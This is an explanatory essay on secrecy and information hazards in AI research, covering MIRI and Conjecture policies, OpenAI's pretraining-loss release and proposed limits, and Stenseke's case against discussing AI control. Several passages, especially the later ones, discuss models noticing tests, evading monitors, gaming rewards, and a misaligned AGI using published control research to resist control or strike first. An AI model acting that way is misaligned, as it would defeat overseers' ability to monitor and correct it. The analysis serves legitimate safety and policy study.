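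In 2018, Soares argued that many others were already trying to persuade people of the danger and that MIRI should concentrate on research. By the time of its 2024 strategy update, which recalled the failure of the 2017 programme, MIRI was putting policy and public communication first, hoping for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than humans. One reader of the update welcomed the change, reasoning that if alignment research can't go faster, capability research has to slow down, but wondered whether people chosen for their technical talent would be good at policy and communication. The new work also requires more openness, because governments are unlikely to restrict a valuable industry because of arguments they aren't allowed to read.

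### Kosoy's call for a shared policy

MIRI had made its decision alone, and apparently everyone else had too. In *Needed*, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2020) asked her peers to work out a common policy. She thought it unreasonable to expect each researcher to decide separately which results to publish, whom to ask for advice, and what to do with a result that seemed too dangerous. Some organisations might already have rules, but as far as she knew they neither shared nor coordinated them.

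She started from a fairly open position. She expected most results to be public as long as no single group could build safe AI alone, because researchers would depend on one another. She thought secrecy would become more attractive near the end, when one group might be able to finish the work without the others.

One commenter doubted that anyone could write rules in advance for discoveries that are by definition surprises. The commenter preferred to consult a few senior colleagues about each case, and pointed out that a researcher can also publish without publicity or under a pseudonym. Another reader replied that software might one day identify the author by writing style. Kosoy thought rules of thumb could still help. She considered a result more dangerous if it supplies more of some ingredient that powerful AI still lacks, if it is practical rather than abstract, and if it would surprise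 the field. She admitted that a list of the missing ingredients might itself be too dangerous to publish.

Another commenter proposed a test that assumes alignment and capability both grow with research, and that the outcome depends on which reaches its threshold first. Under this test, a researcher who contributes little to either, and doesn't know where the thresholds are, should publish a result only if it adds more alignment per unit of capability than research in general does.

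Kosoy found a flaw in this test, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the rest of the world adds 10 units of alignment and 100 of capability each year, a ratio of 0.10, while one careful group adds 10 units of alignment and only 2 of capability. Together they produce 20 and 102, a ratio of about 0.196. The group then gets an unusual result worth 1.5 units of alignment and 10 of capability. Its ratio of 0.15 is better than the rest of the world's, so it passes the test, but publishing it would lower the combined ratio to about 0.192. The group should instead compare the result with the whole field's output, including its own. The better the group's usual work is, the more selective it should therefore be about publishing.

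Nobody can measure the units in this calculation. One reader also objected that Kosoy's approach left out the wider machine learning community. She replied that this was intentional, because her guidelines were for people who shared her view of the risk, and the wider AI community was the group she wanted to withhold things from. Her position is consistent, but it excludes many of the people best able to judge whether an idea is new or would work.

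### Conjecture's secret, private and public projects

Kosoy and others commented on a draft of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which partly did what she had asked for. Leahy and two colleagues had founded the company in late 2021. He had previously helped lead EleutherAI, an open-source research community, and had found it hard to contain dangerous ideas in a group that anyone could join. Because nobody can take information back once it has spread, he wanted research to be private by default, so that people had time to think before deciding whether to publish.

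Conjecture released the policy so that others could hold the company to its promises and adopt compatible rules. The policy covers only information that could speed up AI development, not information that would merely embarrass the company. This limit is useful because a company could easily stretch Bostrom's broad definition of an information hazard. The policy covers, for example, code or theory that makes training faster. It also covers Conjecture's use of, or even interest in, a technique that others have already published, because revealing either would create an attention hazard.

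Every project belongs to one of three classes:

| Class | Who may know about it | How the class can change |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | Becomes private if every member and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as the company or another laboratory | Becomes public if every member agrees and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Everyone | Becomes secret only in rare cases, with the coordinator's agreement |

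Each secret or private project has an access document, which lists who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. Leahy is the "infohazard coordinator" and can see every project. He and each project's leader choose its class at the start. Anyone can ask to begin a project as a secret, and Leahy has to agree unless he can give a good reason to refuse. When someone wants to bring in a new person, the existing members can object, and Leahy decides. Staff share secrets aloud where possible, since written messages leave traces. Anyone who deliberately leaks information, including a senior manager, loses their job. If Leahy is the suspect, another founder judges the case.

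A project can become secret at one person's request, but making it public requires every member, and then outsiders, to agree. One reader pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because each of them has a veto. Another warned that outside advisers often take months to send replies that should take days, and suggested giving them a one-month limit.

The advisers were also supposed to be the main check on the company's judgement. When Conjecture published the policy, it was considering Yudkowsky and three other well-known alignment researchers, but none had yet confirmed. A shorter version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), keeps the requirement but doesn't name any advisers.

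The coordinator's position drew criticism too. If only Leahy knows everything, he has nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, and one reader recommended that two people know all the secrets. Outside critics complained in 2023 that the policy concentrated power in the chief executive and could leave employees unable to tell whether their company was making AI more dangerous. Like the managed access schemes described earlier, the arrangement protects against outsiders by trusting insiders, but here only one person has access to everything.

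### How many people can keep a secret?

Conjecture explained its small circles with a calculation. Suppose each person independently has a probability p of keeping all the company's secrets. Then the probability that thirty people all keep them is p³⁰. The last column below gives Conjecture's figures, and the middle column applies the same formula to a team of five.

| Chance that one person keeps the secrets | All five do | All thirty do |
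|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Even if each person is 95% reliable, a secret that the whole company knows will probably get out. The 95% figure is illustrative and isn't tied to a time period, though Conjecture observed that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years.

The table assumes that people keep secrets independently of one another, which makes it somewhat too pessimistic for a given average reliability. Colleagues share habits, managers and social lives, so they tend to be careful or careless together. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a careful culture, in which each person is 99% reliable, or a careless one, in which each is 91% reliable. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all thirty people stay silent rises from 21% to about 40%. Those are still poor odds when a leak could be catastrophic.

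Small teams help less than one might think from the table. If thirty people, each 95% reliable, work on six separate secret projects, five to a project, each project has a 77% chance of staying secret, but the chance that all six do is back to 21%. Dividing people up limits how much any one of them can give away, but a leak somewhere is still likely.

Secrecy can also make people less reliable. Conjecture's employees were mostly young immigrants who spent much of their social life with colleagues, talking mostly about their projects. The company recognised that someone who feels stressed or isolated is more likely to leak. It considered never assigning anyone to secret work alone, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project so they could offer support, but promised neither.

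### What secrecy does to research

The fullest criticism of these policies came from Beren (2023), a researcher who had worked at Conjecture. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, he writes that he supported secrecy at first but changed his mind after seeing it in practice. He still thinks someone who discovers how to train AI systems a hundred times faster should generally keep quiet about it.

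His main complaint was that secrecy keeps people from having their mistakes corrected. Several times he heard that an idea was too dangerous to share, then learned that it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. People who think an idea is dangerous have little reason to search the literature for it, since they don't plan to pursue it. Even if they search and find nothing, the idea may not be new, because researchers seldom publish their failures and several doctoral students may have already tried it and given up.

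People also gain status from holding such ideas. A dangerous secret makes its owner seem brilliant and responsible, and nobody can show that the idea is worthless without seeing it. Conjecture had tried to prevent this by declaring that access to a secret was not a sign of rank, but saying so may not change how people behave. Beren added that a dishonest leader could use secrecy to deflect questions or stop employees from comparing notes.

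Secrecy hurts newcomers most. Many of the people who built modern machine learning entered the field after 2012, when AlexNet made neural networks popular. Beren argued that most of them could never have contributed if only the experts of 2012 had had access to later results. The usual remedy is to have a small group of trusted people review one another's secret work, but they would soon have too much to read, and there is no reason to expect most of the important ideas to come from them. Capabilities researchers share their work freely and learn from one another, so strict secrecy could slow safety research more than the capabilities research it is meant to hold back.

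Beren proposed that nobody should call an idea an information hazard without strong evidence that it improves capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference, that it works at scale, that the field doesn't already know it, and that it isn't useful for safety. This standard would prevent most false alarms but miss some real dangers. Another alignment researcher replied that the most important ideas may not work at all initially. An early rocket would lose every race against an aeroplane until someone invented the right fuel, and by Beren's standard the fuel would have counted as harmless. A safety researcher would also have to build the thing she was worried about to gather evidence that it works at scale.

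More practically, the same critic suggested that when an idea seems both useful and risky, and capability researchers will probably find and publish it anyway, a safety researcher could work on something else until they do. She loses little by waiting, and nothing if the idea turns out to be wrong.

Beren's evidence is personal observation, and nobody seems to have counted how many supposedly dangerous ideas were new. Still, the evidence fits what happened at the two organisations. MIRI's leaders couldn't say why their programme had failed. Conjecture turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in limited, human-like steps. In 2023, outside critics complained that they couldn't evaluate this plan because the company was withholding the details. They suggested showing them to a few trusted researchers, which would have given Conjecture some criticism at little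 risk.

### Secrets that the listener finds silly

Alignment researchers disagree about what makes AI dangerous, so one may consider an idea trivial while another considers it an exfohazard (information that is dangerous to spread). The forum post *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* argued that anyone told such an idea in confidence should keep it secret, even if they think it is harmless. Nobody knows whose risk model is closest to the truth. If people pass on whatever they personally find harmless, they will eventually pass on something dangerous, or researchers will stop confiding in anyone outside their own camp.

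The post exempts anything the listener already knew or later discovers independently. Without this limit, a stranger could forbid someone to mention birds by declaring birds an exfohazard. The author clarified that only the person who shared the idea can impose the duty, after some readers took the rule to mean that any worried third party could veto a conversation about someone else's work. The listener must keep the idea to herself until the date she would otherwise have learned it.

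This makes it much safer to confide in people, but the date is a guess about something that never happened. The author admitted that a half-remembered secret might steer a researcher towards rediscovering it, and the researcher would then honestly believe she had found it alone. The rule also prevents the listener from publishing a refutation of an idea she thinks is wrong, which is the kind of correction Beren found missing. She can still reply privately to the person who shared it, but that won't help anyone else who holds the same mistaken belief.

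### Which of these policies still operate

Anthropic has described a more flexible approach. In an online reply that others were quoting by March 2023, co-founder Christopher Olah wrote that the company considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. He said it weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI in each case, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe. Another co-founder later said on a podcast that Anthropic publishes its safety research in as much detail as it can so that others can reproduce it, which sounds much more open. Both statements could be true if the company rarely withholds anything, but outsiders can't tell how often it does, or whether it still uses the procedure Olah described.

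MIRI dropped the 2017 programme as its main effort and now puts public campaigning ahead of research, but it isn't clear whether it still keeps its remaining research private by default. Conjecture's policy was still on its website in August 2026, though that doesn't prove that the company still applies it. Conjecture had hoped that others would follow its example, but by mid-2023, according to the company, many had praised the policy and none had publicly committed to anything similar.

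## OpenAI's release of its pretraining measurements in November 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, with a graph of how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 had learned to predict text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that leading laboratories normally treat such figures as trade secrets. OpenAI knowingly gave its rivals information about its progress, whereas MIRI and Conjecture kept alignment research private by default because they feared helping rival developers. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models better, and he proposed defining those limits partly by how well models predict text.

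### What log-perplexity measures

Developers build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict an enormous collection of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Later stages include reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write programs, solve problems and reason at length by rewarding good results. Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that the later stages draw it out.

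To measure how well pretraining has worked, researchers take text the model hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. *Log-perplexity*, also known as cross-entropy loss or just loss, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. For N tokens,

Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0.

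Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.916, and their average, the log-perplexity, is about 1.00. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.7, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each time among 2.7 equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the second token a probability of 0.5 and the other two the same probabilities as before, its log-perplexity is about 0.77.

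By coincidence, those two results are close to the ends of the range OpenAI has covered since 2022. The table lists the values Pachocki discussed. The last column assumes he used natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT: fluent conversation | 2.7 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning | 2.5 |
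| Below 0.8 | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Below 2.2 |
| About 0.76 | A run of solutions to open mathematical problems | 2.1 |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities, not yet known | 2.0 |

The mathematical results made a strong impression inside OpenAI, which had been testing its models on unsolved problems for more than a year. Pachocki recalls that when the company switched to a model at about 0.76, answers to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about appeared one after another in a single chat thread.

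Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He therefore predicts only that something important will appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, and says he doesn't know what. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the essay in his newsletter thezvi, also questioned how much lower loss contributed to the leap in mathematical ability. Nearly everything about AI models has improved over time, so loss and mathematical ability would be correlated even if one had little effect on the other.

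### Faster progress in 2026

The graph alarmed people mainly because of its slope. Ajeya Cotra and two colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the published points. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A developer would need nearly three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

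Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only in small part to help from AI systems. But he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He fears that AI will soon, perhaps as early as 2027, do for pretraining research what it has just done for mathematics. Researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years, so a system that finds such ideas quickly could set off a series of advances. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

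### The limits OpenAI proposed

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he wrote, "that concern is outweighed by the urgency of establishing shared safety measures". Companies can't agree to stop at a certain level of capability without a common way to measure what level they have reached. Ordinary tests work badly for this because they go out of date. GPT-2 would fail nearly every modern test, and the tests used for GPT-2 were too easy by the time of GPT-4. Researchers can, however, apply log-perplexity to any language model.

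Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. After reaching the milestone, developers could pass the limit and agree on the next one. Pachocki also wants them to agree on how to test models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to challenge each model's safety case (the argument that it is safe to use), before anyone starts using them.

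Pachocki expects present methods to become less effective as models improve, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A limit tied to better monitoring therefore makes more sense than a fixed pause, which would end whether or not anyone had learned to supervise the next model.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki named neither the agreement's first limit nor a date for it. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that 0.68 to 0.70 is where he expects new abilities, not the proposed ceiling. No other company had agreed to anything when the essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and endorsed common limits, but he didn't say what OpenAI would do if its rivals refused.

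Regulators can measure computing power more easily than loss, but a limit on loss has one clear advantage, because a developer could stay under a computing limit and still train a much better model by using computing power more efficiently. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, noted that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains. Figures that Anthropic released two weeks later support him. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer.

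But the limits would be hard to choose. No model can reach a log-perplexity of 0, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. Suppose, for illustration, that this floor is 0.60. The fall from 0.99 to 0.91 then closed about a fifth of the remaining distance, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of it. Pachocki expects smaller drops in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, limits spaced at equal intervals would allow larger and larger jumps in ability between safety checks.

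### What stayed private

OpenAI published the scores but withheld the test and the training methods. The test is a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it held out of the training data. To reproduce the curve, an outsider would need that sample and the *base models*, meaning the models after pretraining and before any later training. OpenAI's customers normally use the finished products rather than these.

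OpenAI has good reasons to keep the test private. If it put the sample online, copies would probably end up in the training data of later models, which could then reproduce the code from memory instead of predicting it. The sample is also commercial software. Pachocki says he chose this test because it is the one OpenAI relies on most, so readers at least saw the measure the company uses for its own decisions.

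The secrecy matters because results depend heavily on the choice of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) at the Allen Institute for AI objected to the common practice of reporting a single perplexity for a large, mixed body of text. *Paloma* instead measures models on 546 separate domains, since a model may predict one kind of writing well and another badly. OpenAI's figures cover only its own code. If its newer models trained on more code in the same style, the gains in their scores on this test would overstate their general improvement. Pachocki himself warns that predicting code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

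Training data can matter more than model design. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public data and public methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over that period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. They compared the models on a set of simple question-answering tests rather than by loss on one fixed dataset, because the models had trained on different data. Their experiments were tiny compared with a commercial training run, but OpenAI's models from 2022 and 2026 presumably differ in their data too.

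### Whether the acceleration could be an artefact

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about trends in AI, worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely but possible, and noted that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. The small sample probably doesn't explain the change by itself. Every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard passage would affect all of them, and one new model after another would have to score well by chance. A more plausible cause is a change in the training data that happened to suit the test, which outsiders cannot rule out.

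Mowshowitz also reported a concern about tokens. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the graph corrects for this. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 180. If the first model's tokeniser splits the passage into 200 tokens and the second's splits it into 180 longer ones, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00, so the second model wrongly appears worse.

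An uncorrected change of tokeniser would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the early part of the curve too flat and exaggerating the sevenfold acceleration. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 if the models on that part of the graph share a tokeniser.

### Microsoft and Anthropic publish their own figures

Cotra welcomed the release and hoped other companies would follow, and two soon did. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had allowed Microsoft to use the test and the two models share a tokeniser, so the scores are directly comparable. For other laboratories, Suleyman suggested reporting loss per byte of text instead of per token, which removes the effect of the tokeniser, and using new test sets that everyone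 can share.

Microsoft is an unusual rival, however. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, is its main cloud partner and holds a licence to its technology until 2032. OpenAI's willingness to let Microsoft use the test is therefore weak evidence that competitors would do the same for one another.

Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the AI 2027 scenario, thanked OpenAI for the figures and added, "More than Anthropic did!" METR had just finished a long investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had redacted some of the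 findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. According to a German version of the METR report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers advance.

Nathan Calvin, a commentator Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's own loss figures, though he had no inside information. He argued that the figures couldn't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish its own. Mowshowitz thought the obstacle to publication might be legal. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and US securities law discourages companies from releasing new information in the weeks after a sale. He expected to wait until at least 14 December.

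Anthropic published its curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said that he was responding in kind. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but doubts that it can serve as a limit by itself, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

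OpenAI's own models illustrate this well. Kaplan compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. IT之家 gives the figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is much more capable. Three Claude models, from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly equal losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140. This weakness, which Pachocki had listed himself, arises because reasoning at length before answering doesn't reduce perplexity. His proposal also mentions unspecified "other measurements", and judging by Kaplan's figures, it would probably have to rely heavily on them.

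Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure once a limit depended on it, or get around the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning. He considers the second response itself risky, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase the score rather than do the task. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining misbehaved somewhat less, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, a large one. Kaplan acknowledged that larger models are also better at noticing tests, so some of this improvement may not be real.

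He would have developers test finished models for general ability and for skill at evading monitors, track how much AI speeds up their research, keep outside auditors on site, and wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. These five requirements would cover more of the danger than a limit on loss, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a company had complied.

### Secret development and the fear of a race

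In 2025 Kokotajlo argued that secretly training artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, would be unsafe. A small group inside one company would have to judge whether the system was aligned, and nobody outside would know enough to correct their mistakes. The group's members would probably share the same test results, employer and wish to finish, so they might well miss the same problems.

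OpenAI's graph partly addresses this concern because it includes an unreleased internal model. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes on the METR report, observed that outsiders could see the acceleration at Anthropic only once they knew about its internal models. People who judge progress by released products will always be some months behind, and that delay may matter in a fast-moving field.

But Kokotajlo's argument is about alignment, and log-perplexity measures only prediction. A model that scores 0.70 might be honest or deceptive. To correct a company's judgement about whether its model is honest, outsiders would need the results of its safety tests and the reasoning behind its safety case. Pachocki's proposal to let developers challenge one another's safety cases would help more than the graph does, even if the public never saw those cases.

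Publishing progress data can also encourage a race. A company that learns it is behind may cut its safety testing to catch up, and investors or governments may press it to do so. Mowshowitz read the essay's graph as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after pretraining, and that pretraining then began to improve quickly again. A rival that had given up on better pretraining now has a reason to return to it and a rough idea of what it might gain. In Bostrom's terms this is an idea hazard, because the general idea helps rivals even without the details.

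The strongest rivals probably knew most of this. Microsoft and Anthropic were already measuring their own losses, and Anthropic had seen its own progress speed up. The omitted details also limit the harm, because a rival can't work out exactly how far ahead or behind it is without the test sample, or copy the improvement without the training methods. The public and its representatives had no comparable source. In the terms of the earlier worked example, rivals were likely to know the gist anyway and everyone else was unlikely to, which favours publication. The slope is the main exception, since it shows any competitor that OpenAI has sped up, whatever test the company used.

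Publishing more data could also ease a race if rivals have been overestimating one another. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. It argues that influential forecasts, including AI 2027, greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it had released less. His conclusion is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's alarm, and readers can compare the two only because OpenAI published both kinds of data.

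The shared limits would require more disclosure than this. Companies would have to measure their models on the same text, which would show them who was ahead. Microsoft's announcement already reads a little like an entry in a league table. An independent body could avoid revealing the ranking by keeping a test that no developer had seen, running it on each company's base models, and publishing only whether each model was within the limit. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's pretraining data during their investigation, so at least one developer has been willing to show outsiders this kind of information.

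## Stenseke's case for not discussing how to control a superintelligence

Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University in Sweden, is concerned about what a future AI system might learn from published research. In *Counter-productivity and suspicion*, Stenseke (2025) defends two arguments that people who worry about the *control problem* should not talk about it. The control problem is how to control a superintelligent AI whose goals or actions might conflict with human interests.

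In the LessWrong post *Don't talk about the AGI control problem*, Stenseke recalls that about ten years earlier, after reading Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others on AI risk, he wondered whether public discussion of how to control a superintelligence would help one resist control if it ever appeared. He thought the idea was silly and dropped it. When he returned to it a year before the post, he found that hardly anyone had developed it and that it was less silly than he had assumed.

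### The two arguments

Stenseke summarises each argument in a sentence. Reconstructed from that summary, the argument from counter-productivity runs roughly as follows:

1. A future AGI may be misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers didn't intend.
2. If people discuss their efforts to control AGI in public, a misaligned AGI can learn about them.
3. An AGI that learned about these efforts could resist them better than one that hadn't.
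4. People who worry about the control problem have a reason not to make AGI harder to control.
5. They therefore have a reason not to discuss control efforts in public.

The argument from suspicion has a similar shape:

1. If people discuss the control problem in public, an AGI can learn about the discussion.
2. The discussion may make humanity look more threatening to the AGI than it otherwise would.
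3. An AGI that sees humanity as a threat is more likely to harm it.
4. People who worry about the control problem have a reason to avoid this.
5. They therefore have a reason not to discuss the control problem in public.

The third premise of the first argument and the second premise of the second are the most open to dispute. Both depend on publication making a difference, so both fail if the AGI would have known the same things, or been equally suspicious, without it.

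The premise that an AGI could read the discussion is easier to accept. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous*, another forum post, points out that developers collect most of the public internet to train language models. That includes research papers, blog posts, audit reports and forum threads about models that misbehaved. Future models may therefore learn both the findings and the public's reactions to them. Those reactions matter for the argument from suspicion, because an angry thread about a safety paper may look much more hostile than the paper.

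The two arguments are also separate and would restrict different things. The first would restrict a friendly paper that explained a control method in detail, while the second might not. Only the second would restrict an angry essay demanding that people destroy every AI system, because the essay would contain nothing technical that an AGI could use.

Stenseke claims only *pro tanto* support for the policy, meaning that his reasons count in its favour but other reasons can outweigh them. He had put the case more strongly in the abstract of his February 2025 talk, *First rule of the AI control problem*. There he described two arguments that "independently recommend" silence, and wrote that work on the control problem *will* make humanity appear threatening unless people keep it secret. By July, he claimed in the paper only that open discussion *may* do so.

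### What a superintelligence could work out unaided

One objection to the argument from counter-productivity is that a superintelligence wouldn't need to read published papers. If human researchers can think of a way to control it, a much more intelligent system can presumably think of the same method and prepare for it. This is the counterfactual discovery argument applied to the AI instead of an attacker.

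The objection works better for general ideas than for particular facts. A very intelligent system might reconstruct the whole theory of AI control from first principles, just as a good mathematician can prove a theorem she has never read. But it could not deduce a particular company's safeguards this way, because they depend on choices the staff happened to make. It would need evidence, which a published description would provide.

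The objection also assumes that the AI is already far more intelligent than people. A less capable system might fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", where it could use a result but could not have found it itself. The table below uses invented numbers to show how this might apply to AI systems. The last column is the chance that a system could use a published idea multiplied by the chance that it would not have thought of the idea itself.

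| AI system | Could use the idea | Would have thought of it anyway | Publication makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below human level | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Around human level | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| Far above human level | 100% | 99% | 1% |

On these numbers, publication hardly matters for the superintelligence that Stenseke's argument is about, but it matters a lot for the systems that come before it. Publication could still matter for the superintelligence if those earlier systems help to build it, since losing control of one of them might be enough to lose control of the superintelligence too. The argument from counter-productivity therefore survives the objection, but it applies only to a limited period. It is strongest if AI passes slowly through the human range of ability and weakest if AI skips that range.

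A different objection comes from computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers have mostly followed his advice, because designs leak and a secret design gets too little criticism. By the same reasoning, a control method that works only while the AI doesn't know about it is a poor method, and researchers should look for one that would still work if the AI had read every paper on the subject.

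A control method that works even when the AI knows about it would be ideal, but nobody knows whether one exists for a superintelligence. Kerckhoffs's principle still requires keeping the key secret, so it supports some secrecy, but much less than silence. Researchers would publish the general approach, and each developer would keep the details of its own safeguards private. The principle also helps researchers sort their results. If a safeguard would fail once the AI knew about it, they have a reason to keep it private, but a stronger reason not to depend on it.

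Knowledge of safeguards can also discourage misbehaviour. A visible security camera prevents some thefts that a hidden one would only record. An AGI that expects to be caught might decide that cooperating is safer, but it can only expect this if it knows that people are watching. How well this deterrent works depends on whether the system has something to lose and a realistic idea of its chances.

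### Whether the discussion looks threatening

The argument from suspicion resembles an old problem in the theory of war. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. If an AGI and humanity were in this position, evidence that humanity planned to restrain the AGI would make the AGI more likely to act first.

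A few thousand research papers may make very little difference to an AGI's opinion of us. An AGI trained on human writing would already know about our wars, our treatment of animals, and a century of films and novels in which people fight robots. It would probably also notice that people were testing and monitoring it. The papers could still matter more than the films if the AGI can tell fiction from a plan, because the people who wrote them might do what they describe.

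The discussion could also be reassuring. Much of it concerns what could go wrong for people, and some concerns how people and AI systems might cooperate or what people might owe AI systems. A reader who saw all of it might conclude that humanity was frightened and cautious rather than hostile. But fear may not look less threatening than hostility, since the danger in Schelling's example is a frightened man with a gun.

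Secrecy may itself create suspicion. If an AGI discovered that the people most worried about it had agreed to stop discussing it in public, it could reasonably infer that they were hiding a plan from it, and a hidden plan usually looks worse than an open one. The argument from suspicion therefore supports silence only if the AGI is unlikely to find out about the silence. Stenseke has published the arguments for silence in an academic journal, where an AGI could find them.

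Humanity threatens an AGI only if people could stop it or shut it down. A system far beyond human abilities might regard our plans as insignificant, and remove us or leave us alone for other reasons. A weak system might fear us but could do little about it. Suspicion, like counter-productivity, is most dangerous between these extremes, when each side could seriously harm the other.

### Why the policy remains undecided

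Stenseke considers objections to the two arguments and concludes that the objections fail. He also considers objections to the policy of silence, and finds it inconclusive whether people should adopt it. These conclusions are compatible because better reasons for talking can outweigh good reasons for silence.

The main reason for talking is that people who work in secret make mistakes that others would have caught. Suppose a secret control method has a 70% chance of working on an AGI that knows nothing about it, and a 50% chance on one that does. Suppose also that publishing it would bring criticism that improved it by ten percentage points, so the published version would work 60% of the time. If L is the chance that the AGI learns about the secret method anyway, then

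Chance that the secret method works = 0.7 − 0.2L

Secrecy is better if L is below 50%. If L is 20%, the secret method would work 66% of the time, but at 80% it would work only 54% of the time. L has to cover every way the AGI might find out, including a leak, a theft and its own reasoning. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone could accept both of Stenseke's arguments and still be unsure about the policy. Nobody has a good estimate of L, or of how much criticism would improve a method for controlling a system that doesn't exist yet.

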